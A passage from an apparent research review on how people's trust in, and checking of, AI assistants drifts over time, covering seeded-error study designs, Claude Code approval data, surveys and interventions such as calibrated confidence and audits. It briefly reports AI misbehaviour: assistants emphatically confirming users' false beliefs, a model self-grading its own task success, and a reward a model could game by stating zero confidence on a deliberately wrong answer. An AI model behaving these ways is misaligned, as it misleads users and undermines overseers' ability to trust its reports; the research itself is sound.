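Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) provide data in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* on how little an overall accuracy figure can reveal. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. For each question, they took the most common answer among three people. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, in random order and each with a short reason.

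| | Without help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy barely moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. People did 7.3 points better on the 65.3% of questions Sonnet got right, which added about 4.8 points to the total, and 16.1 points worse on the questions it got wrong, which took away about 5.6. A second kind of help, in which Google's model Gemini divided the question into parts, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%. But on the questions Gemini got wrong, accuracy still fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

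People mostly didn't choose the correct alternatives in the candidate lists. On one set of deception questions, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of those who chose a candidate picked the right one. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking.

The comparison is observational, since Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. They also classified the model as right or wrong by the answer it gave alone, which may differ from the advice people saw. And they compared people with and without help rather than following the same people over time. Still, a company that tracked only its staff's overall accuracy could miss a change of this size.

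### Designing a study of drift

A study of drift needs separate logs of the assistant's accuracy, its expressed confidence and how much the user checks its answers. Someone other than the user should measure accuracy by grading a random sample of answers, including those the user accepted without checking, because the number of errors the user finds depends on how much they check. The confidence log should record percentages and hedges, so that researchers can tell whether the user started checking less when the assistant began to sound more confident.

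The checking log should record what she did to check an answer, such as opening a filing or running a test, as well as whether she accepted it. Chat logs alone would miss much of what she did. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) observes that most research infers overreliance from outcomes, such as whether people adopt wrong answers, and that less work looks at behaviour along the way.

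An assistant makes fewer errors as it improves, so the user's catch rate gets harder to measure just when complacency becomes more likely. Seeded errors solve this problem. The software selects a random 2% of answers, all of them correct, and puts an error in each before the user sees it, for example by changing a revenue figure or removing a termination clause. It records whether the user catches the error, then restores the correct answer before the work goes further.

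The seeded errors should resemble the assistant's real ones and come from a fixed collection in random order, so that those in month 6 are as hard to find as those in month 1. Researchers should tell users in general terms that the study includes seeded errors. This may make users more careful, which would raise their measured catch rate above their usual one. Revealing each error straight away would also train them to look for more, so a study that only aims to measure drift should reveal the errors at the end.

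Measures of drift should also account for the difficulty of the ordinary work. In Biswas's simulation, overreliance rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest, with no change in how users made decisions. Someone who trusts an assistant more may give it harder work, so researchers should compare sessions on the same kind of task, such as contract summaries or tax questions.

They can then model each user over time:

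log-odds of catching a seeded error = *a* + *b* × month + difficulty + assistant version

Each user has a separate starting point *a* and slope *b*. A fall from 60% to 25% over five months is a change in log-odds from 0.41 to −1.10, so *b* is about −0.30 a month. A multilevel version estimates all the users together and pulls the noisiest individual slopes towards the average. The same equation with "checking an answer" as the outcome would show whether the checking rate fell too. To measure drift, researchers still have to compare the slope with the change that the graded accuracy and the effort of checking would justify.

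Measuring trust many times during a collaboration is better than measuring it only at the start and end. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who relies on an AI at first, grows cautious after some errors, and relaxes again when it proves reliable. Two measurements of this programmer's trust could suggest that it rose, fell or didn't change, depending on when they were taken.

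### How many seeded errors are enough

To compare catch rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in two periods, a standard approximation for the number of seeded errors needed in each is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

| Change in catch rate | Seeded errors per period | Answers per period, if 2% contain a seeded error |
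|---|---|---|
| 60% to 25% | 28 | 1,400 |
| 60% to 40% | 95 | 4,750 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 19,250 |

An analyst who has 20 sessions a month, with 100 answers in each, would see about 40 seeded errors a month. That is enough to detect a collapse like the one in the example, but not a decline of 10 or even 20 points. Raising the seeding rate to 20% would give her 400, but the assistant would be noticeably worse and she would probably trust it less.

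Studying more people is a better solution. Suppose each user sees 40 seeded errors in each period and the average catch rate falls from 60% to 50%. If everyone declined by the same amount, ten users would be enough. People surely differ, however. If their individual declines vary with a standard deviation of *s*, the number of users needed is

*N* = 7.85 × [*s*² + (0.24 + 0.25) / 40] / 0.10²

With *s* = 0.15, that comes to 28 users. Doubling the seeded errors to 80 per user reduces the number only to 23, because adding errors doesn't reduce the differences between users.

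### Model updates and missing users

The provider will probably update the assistant during a six-month study. If the catch rate falls afterwards, users may have relaxed because they heard that the new version was better, or they may have been relaxing anyway. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving a random half of the users the update a month before the rest and drawing everyone's seeded errors from the same collection. A fall that appears in both halves at once can't be due to the update. If the provider updates everyone on the same day, the study can record the date but can't fully separate the effect of the update from that of other changes that month.

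When users leave, it can look as if behaviour has drifted. Suppose 50 people each catch 60% of seeded errors and another 50 each catch 20%, for an average of 40%. The careful users find more mistakes, and 30 of them give up on the assistant. The average among the remaining 70 is 31%, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Researchers can avoid this mistake by tracking each person's catch rate, but they still won't know how those who left would have behaved later. They should compare the earlier records of those who left with those of the people who stayed, and ask those who left why they stopped.

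Lost records can mislead in the same way. On one set of questions, Shi and colleagues' software initially discarded 25.8% of the answers from people working without help, because they had typed those answers in an unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% of the answers from people using Gemini's help. That difference produced most of the apparent benefit of using Gemini. In a study of drift, a new interface in month 4 could change the share of records lost and so distort the comparison between early and late sessions.

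## What usage over weeks and months shows

The long-term evidence comes from usage records, repeated surveys and a few experiments. Most measure only one or two of the things that matter, which are trust, checking and missed errors. No study yet seems to have followed the same people over many months with graded answers, logged checks and planted errors, which would be the best test of the loop.

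### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

The largest records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
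|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

These records show how users supervise the agent, but they do not measure trust or count the errors that users missed. Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise. In its account, new users inspect each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in auto-approval could also mean that people scrutinise the agent less as they come to trust it, and Anthropic does suggest that trust accumulates.

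The reasons for interrupting give this interpretation some support, though less than the raw figures suggest. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, and in 32% the user supplied missing context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. If new and experienced users interrupted for the same mix of reasons, interruptions to supply context or corrections rose from about 1.6% of turns among new users to 2.9% among experienced ones. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

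Interrupting works only for problems the user can see. A developer may notice an agent editing the wrong file but miss a wrong formula in the right one. Software is also easier to test than most work. An analyst who let an assistant compile a whole report might see no reason to interrupt.

The figures don't show that individual users changed, either. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who use the tool that much may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Because everyone begins with manual approval, some of the rise may also come from people discovering the setting. A later, larger analysis by Anthropic doesn't solve this, because it covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each.

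Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If staff intervened less because the agent had improved, their greater trust was justified. But Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so a failed task would count as a success if Claude missed the error.

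The agent can prompt even a trusting user to look at its work by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. But Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments. A user who gets used to its questions could also take their absence as a sign that all is well.

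### What an approval catches

Users who stop approving each action may not give up much protection. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that people approved 97% of permission prompts in real use. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that they were careless. But in a separate test, only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused a planted dangerous command. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

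The test measured how many errors were caught, as seeded errors would, but it did not measure trust. If manual approval stops 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto-approval stops none, new users, who approve by hand in about 80% of sessions, would stop 10.9% of them. Experienced users, who approve by hand in about 60%, would stop 8.2%. Doubling auto-approval from 20% to 40% of sessions would therefore let through fewer than 3 more dangerous commands in every 100, a small difference because manual approval stops so few.

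The fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, so it is weak evidence of what happens over months. Fifty harmless requests might raise a tester's trust, which the loop depends on, but they might also bore the tester or make clicking "approve" a habit. Testers may also take less care than developers whose own files are at risk. Anthropic published the results when it was replacing routine manual approval with an automatic classifier, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

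Developers' own accounts suggest that many approvals are cursory. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The survey covered seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords and other secrets, and 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

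A developer can therefore check an agent's code carefully but pay little attention to what the agent did while writing it. Similarly, the analyst could read every line of a report without asking which client folders the assistant had opened.

The survey also gives some evidence on whether experienced users have merely changed how they supervise agents. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who granted agents more autonomy compensated with other forms of oversight. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. However, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

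Developers who knew about the risks of agents tended to review actions less carefully. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

The survey measured the checking that developers reported at a single point in time, so it can't show whether they were more careful a year earlier. It also didn't measure trust or missed errors.

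### When people use AI more without trusting it more

Repeated surveys can show whether attitudes change as use grows. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Used AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
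| Used AI for difficult problems | 52% | 53% | 74% |
| Average rating of AI's reliability, out of 8 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Average rating of data safety, out of 8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Confident of solving difficult problems alone | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| Confident of checking answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |

Trust in the AI's reliability rose a little, while trust in how it handled data fell. If asked only whether they trusted AI, these people could have answered either way. The loop concerns trust in accuracy, so the growing worry about data isn't evidence for or against it.

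Participants became less confident that they could check answers to difficult problems while more of them were taking such problems to the AI. This could be serious, but the evidence is thin. The first and last figures correspond to about 18 of 21 people and 15 of 22, a gap that chance could easily produce. The fall from the second wave is larger, but people joined and left between waves, so it may reflect a change in who answered. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and had no comparison group.

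Participants in the study reported whether they could check answers, but they were not observed checking them. They also worked on four set problems, which were graded. In the last wave, only 48% solved the hardest problem, maximising a profit under constraints, although 94% said they thought the AI's solution was correct. Only people who had used ChatGPT on the problem were asked about its solution, so the two percentages may describe different groups.

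The share of participants who used AI to check whether something was correct also rose, from 52% to 70%. If they asked the same system that had produced the answer, they risked repeating the mistake of the *Royal Majesty*'s officers, who kept checking their map against the receiver that supplied its data.

Larger surveys of programmers have found that distrust of AI's accuracy has grown along with its use. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, the share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%.

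This counts against a simple loop in which trust rises steadily with use. Programmers see many of an AI's errors when their code fails, so balancing feedback may be limiting their trust. But average trust among users can also fall without anyone changing their mind, if employers tell sceptics to start using the tools.

More errors can get through even as trust falls. Suppose the analyst asks her assistant 100 questions a session and checks 30 of the answers. If 10% of answers are wrong and she catches 80% of the errors in those she checks, she misses 7.6 errors on average. A year later she trusts the assistant less and checks 40% of its answers, but she now asks 300 questions a session. At the same error and detection rates, she misses 20.4 errors, because the number of questions has grown more than the share of answers she checks. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would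 have to ask people how many answers they leave unchecked, as well as how much they trust the tool.

Surveys of changing groups also can't show how one person's trust develops. Patricia Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, addresses this with laboratory experiments and fieldwork on repeated encounters. It studies trust and reliance, not how often people check or how many errors they miss. According to the University of Zurich's *Patricia Kahr receives her Doctorate!*, the thesis found that early experiences may anchor how people behave later. That would fit the version of the minimal model in which a first impression hardly ever changes, and it would make the analyst's first few weeks with an assistant unusually important. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), which reports one of the experiments, examined how the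 timing of occasional errors affects people's stated trust and their willingness to follow advice. Measuring both is useful because reliance can change while stated trust stays the same, as the hotel-review experiment showed.

### A year of rated conversations

Conversation records can show when a user defers to an assistant or an assistant confirms a false belief. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to screen and classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over their personal decisions.

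Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. The analyst's questions about filings and contracts are probably closer to the software conversations.

When a conversation risked distorting a user's beliefs, the problem usually grew as the conversation went on. The user sought confirmation, the assistant gave it, often emphatically, and the user built on the answer. This resembles how a user becomes surer of her own idea. But Sharma and colleagues studied this only within single conversations and did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

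The evidence about change over time comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose during the year, particularly from about June, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole increase.

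The rise roughly coincides with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or different people may have started giving ratings. Better models could even raise the risky share without any increase in the number of risky conversations. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 400 are about simple failures and another 40 are risky, so the risky share is 4%. If an improved model halves the number of failures, users rate only 800 conversations, and the same 40 risky ones make up 5%.

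The ratings are more direct evidence about whether unnoticed errors leave trust intact. Users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to conversations in general. This was also true when the text suggested they had come to believe something false. They gave a thumbs-up much less often than average when they had acted on the assistant's advice in a way that didn't reflect their own values, often with signs of regret. So people seem to have marked the assistant down for harm they recognised but not for false beliefs they still held.

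Approval is not the same as trust, and these were different people discussing different things. The records also can't show whether anyone checked the assistant's claims elsewhere.

### Losing the ability to check

A user who keeps checking the assistant's output as often as before may still get worse at catching errors. If the assistant does the work that once kept her skills sharp, her detection rate, *d*, could fall slowly over months or years, even if she trusts the assistant no more than she did at the start.

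The best-known field evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

The study compared 795 patients seen before the centres introduced AI with 648 different patients seen afterwards, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Critics also pointed out that the centres were doing many more colonoscopies by then, and that tired doctors might miss more growths. The researchers measured what doctors found, not how much they trusted the AI. The doctors also weren't checking an AI's answers, though finding a growth unaided takes much the same skill as noticing that an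 AI has missed one.

Randomised trials address the problem that the groups being compared may have differed from the start. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it, although a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui found lasting losses in undergraduates' performance after AI-assisted coursework. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people, some of whom could use GPT-5 for a series of problems. The researchers then removed it without warning and compared everyone's performance on three final problems.

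| Experiment | Task | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could meet that requirement without knowing any mathematics. In the second experiment, they selected people with a short test before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems in the second experiment could have been due to chance.

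How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in motivation.

The gap may also reflect missed practice more than lost skill, since people without the AI had just worked through about a dozen problems. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they can't tell whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Participants also had nothing to gain by solving the last problems. The trials measured errors in unaided work, not trust or checking.

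People may check an AI's work less over time even if they don't trust it more. Liu and colleagues propose that when an AI finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take seconds, and working unaided feels more laborious than before. Each task they hand over makes them more tempted to hand over the next. For the analyst, opening a filing still takes five minutes, but it may start to feel like fifteen. Under the break-even rule, she would then check less even if her estimate of the assistant's error rate had not changed.

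Skill loss could also raise her trust. In the colonoscopy study, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell by about a fifth. If the analyst's detection rate fell by the same proportion, from 0.80 to 0.63, 100 checks would reveal 6.3 errors on average instead of 8, even though the assistant was no better than before. Even if she divided the errors she found by the checks she made, she would conclude that the assistant had improved.

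## What interventions weaken the loop

An intervention can change how sure the assistant sounds, when people check its answers, what they learn about its errors, or what it stores about its users. Researchers have tested several such interventions, but seldom for longer than an hour. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) makes this point about prompts that encourage people to reflect, and it applies to most of the results below.

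### Training models to state uncertainty

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers only, so sounding certain costs it nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. Let *g* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *q* be the confidence the model states. The reward is

*g* − (*q* − *g*)²

As with the Brier-based scorer described earlier, the model earns the highest average score by stating its true chance of being right, *p*. That average is *p*², so the model also scores higher by becoming more accurate.

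The penalty alone would not work, because a model could avoid it completely by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The penalty also has to be limited in size. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average combined reward of −0.19, so the model would do better with the deliberately wrong answer, which earns zero.

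Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on questions whose supporting paragraphs were sometimes missing. They then tested it on those questions and on six unfamiliar sets.

| | Ordinary reward | Reward with confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar task | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE), familiar task | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, familiar task | 0.50 | 0.69 |
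| Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, unfamiliar tasks | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, unfamiliar tasks | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The rise from 0.50 to nearly 0.70 matters most to the analyst because it would help her choose which answers to check. But on unfamiliar tasks, the model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by 21 points on average.

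The training may reduce accuracy. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that changing the weight of this penalty traded accuracy against calibration and did not consistently improve both. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to limit the loss of accuracy by also using the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

Stated confidence may also measure a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models and found that their stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether they would later stand by an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right.

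### Showing uncertainty to users

Better-calibrated wording helps people judge whether a model's answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and did not measure whether people checked the answers.

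Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, recorded whether people checked a language model's answers. They gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions along with the model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers right |
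|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the uncertainty displays improved accuracy. People who saw a score for each step also checked less than people who saw no uncertainty display, clicking links on 32% of questions instead of 56% and searching the web on 25% instead of 34%. The scores made them less confident in their own answers, but they seem to have used the scores in place of outside evidence.

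The researchers deliberately used the model's own confidence scores, which are often too high, so better-calibrated scores might have helped more. Even so, a company that adds confidence scores to an assistant should record whether people still open the sources.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a problem before they can accept an AI's answer. They might have to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer, or click to see it.

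Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an early experiment by Harvard researchers with about 200 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and was right 75% of the time.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click to see it. These extra steps raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, less than half of the way to the 49% reached by people who had no AI. The steps didn't improve accuracy over all the meals (57% against 56%), so people probably did slightly worse with them when the AI was right.

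Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In that study, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased advice, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions that might suit longer work. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing projects, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to look for assumptions in the plan, some to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither.

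People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and those who considered a changed step accepted them most often, but neither group differed detectably from people who did no exercise. After adjusting for differences between people and projects, Ghosh and colleagues found that looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than doing no exercise (odds ratio 0.45). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that either exercise was better than no exercise.

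People may take a fluent explanation as a sign that the answer is right. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

An assistant could make checking easier by giving the page and line for every figure. If catching an error saves an hour and the analyst catches 80% of errors, a five-minute check is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 10.4%, while the threshold for a one-minute check is 2.1%. She would still have to open the filing, since the quoted line could be wrong.

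### Adjusting the help to the user's trust

Forcing everyone to slow down wastes the time of people who are already careful. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested interventions that appeared only when a user's trust was unusually high or low.

Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. On each one, they:

1. answered alone;
2. saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then made a final decision;
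3. learned the right answer;
4. rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them.

The latest rating determined what the system did on the next problem. Some participants answered school science questions with either a calibrated or an overconfident AI. Others, who were doctors, worked with a calibrated AI to diagnose patients from written symptoms.

Without any intervention, trust strongly predicted whether people followed the AI's advice. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

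When trust was below 5, the system added three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer. When trust was above 8, it gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The table compares users who received these messages with users who never did. The ranges cover the three settings, and the figures include only problems where the user's first answer differed from the AI's and trust was past the relevant threshold.

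| | Trust below 5: reasons the AI may be right | Trust above 8: reasons the AI may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting right advice | 13–31% lower | – |
| Accepting wrong advice | – | 10–23% lower |
| Both kinds of mistake together | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

Using supporting explanations and counterarguments in the same session combined their benefits. Showing a message every time the user and the AI disagreed worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate, and with the overconfident AI, constant counterarguments left high-trust users worse off than no counterarguments.

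Making people consider the AI's advice for ten seconds before deciding also reduced their mistakes when their trust was high, at least for science questions with the calibrated AI. A ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did little when trust was low.

These are some of the best results for any intervention on the loop, but they depend on information that the analyst's assistant wouldn't have. Participants learned the right answer and reported their trust every time. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, their models were especially poor at detecting very high and very low trust.

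Comparing only the high-trust moments can also mislead, because a counterargument can change a user's later trust. The people who still report high trust after several counterarguments may differ from those who report it after none. The groups had only 20 or 30 people each, and the science sessions lasted about 15 minutes. A trust rating above 8 may also be justified if the AI is nearly always right. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that developers could use the same knowledge of users' trust to manipulate them.

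### Feedback, failure practice and random audits

Outcome feedback changes how errors affect trust. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, people had to find out the right answers before they learned to discount an adviser that was always wrong. But feedback can also make people overreact.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, had 1,511 people predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. The AI predicted this better than they did. Outcome feedback made people follow the AI more, and its effect was larger and more reliable than that of explaining how the AI worked. However, people's predictions hardly improved.

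Part of the reason was that some people moved past the AI's advice or away from it. If a user first predicts 40% and the AI predicts 60%, moving to 70% goes past the advice and moving to 30% goes away from it. People often moved away from the advice after following it on an earlier couple and finding that their own first prediction had been better. One outcome is weak evidence of whether a 60% prediction was good, so a summary of many outcomes might have been more useful to them.

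An older intervention is to have people practice with a system that fails. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Some had seen the aid fail during training, while others had only been told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterward, though still not completely. A new user of an AI assistant could similarly spend a first session on answers with planted errors, then see which errors she missed. The coders in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after seeing their results, although practice could also explain the improvement.

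In a random audit, someone other than the user samples the assistant's answers, checks them against the original sources and tells the team how many were wrong. The amount of evidence the user gets about the assistant then no longer depends on how much she trusts it. The audit can continue for as long as the team uses the assistant.

The argument for audits rests more on arithmetic than on experiments with AI users. If 10% of answers are wrong and the auditor catches 80% of errors, a weekly audit of 15 answers will find no errors in 29% of weeks. The chance of finding none over four weeks is less than 1%. The auditor should therefore report running totals, because one clean week could raise the team's trust in the assistant without good reason.

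### Threat images at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners find out immediately that a threat they spotted was artificial, and managers track how many each screener finds. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

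At the European airport studied, screeners found 88% of the inserted threats. This doesn't show that the system keeps screeners alert, which would require comparing them with screeners who saw no inserted threats. It also may not reflect how well they find real threats, because screeners could learn to look for bad editing instead of weapons. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags.

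*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) provides laboratory evidence that seeding improves attention. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and earlier attempts to solve this by making them wait before responding had failed. In the study, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 trials with feedback helped students find more of the rare Ts, whether the added trials came in one block or were scattered among the others. The students also searched about 8% longer before deciding that there was no T.

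In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Seeding wrong revenue figures might therefore do little to help the analyst notice a missing termination clause.

The benefit also seemed to come less from the feedback itself than from making targets feel more common. Scattering the extra trials raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If software seeds errors into 2% of the answers the analyst receives, the share that are wrong rises only from 10% to 12%. That may be enough to measure her catch rate over several months but too little to make her more careful.

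### Limiting memory and starting a fresh session

If an assistant agrees more with users whose views it has stored, a company could limit what the assistant stores. It might keep an analyst's preferred currency and report format but delete her theories about why profits fell. A shorter memory is not necessarily safer. In the study of students by Jain and colleagues, a short profile made three of the five models more sycophantic than the full chat history did. A summary may drop most of what the user said but keep the opinions that affect the next answer.

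To check the revenue figure, the analyst could switch memory off, open a new conversation, supply the filing and ask for the figure without mentioning the one she already has. The model would then have neither her earlier remarks nor its own earlier answer to agree with. Neutral wording also matters, because models in the Meta study corrected users less often when the users signalled that they didn't want disagreement.

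No experiment appears to have tested whether either change helps people catch more errors over time. A fresh session loses earlier context, such as last week's explanation that the company restated its accounts, and may therefore report the originally published revenue. The same model may also misread the same table twice, so agreement between two sessions is weaker evidence than the filing itself. Disagreement is more useful because it gives the analyst a reason to open the filing.

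### Getting used to warnings and avoiding friction

A warning on every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong, 90 of the warnings are false alarms, and people have good reason to stop reading them. If the assistant instead flags 20 answers, including 5 of the 10 wrong ones, one flagged answer in four is wrong.

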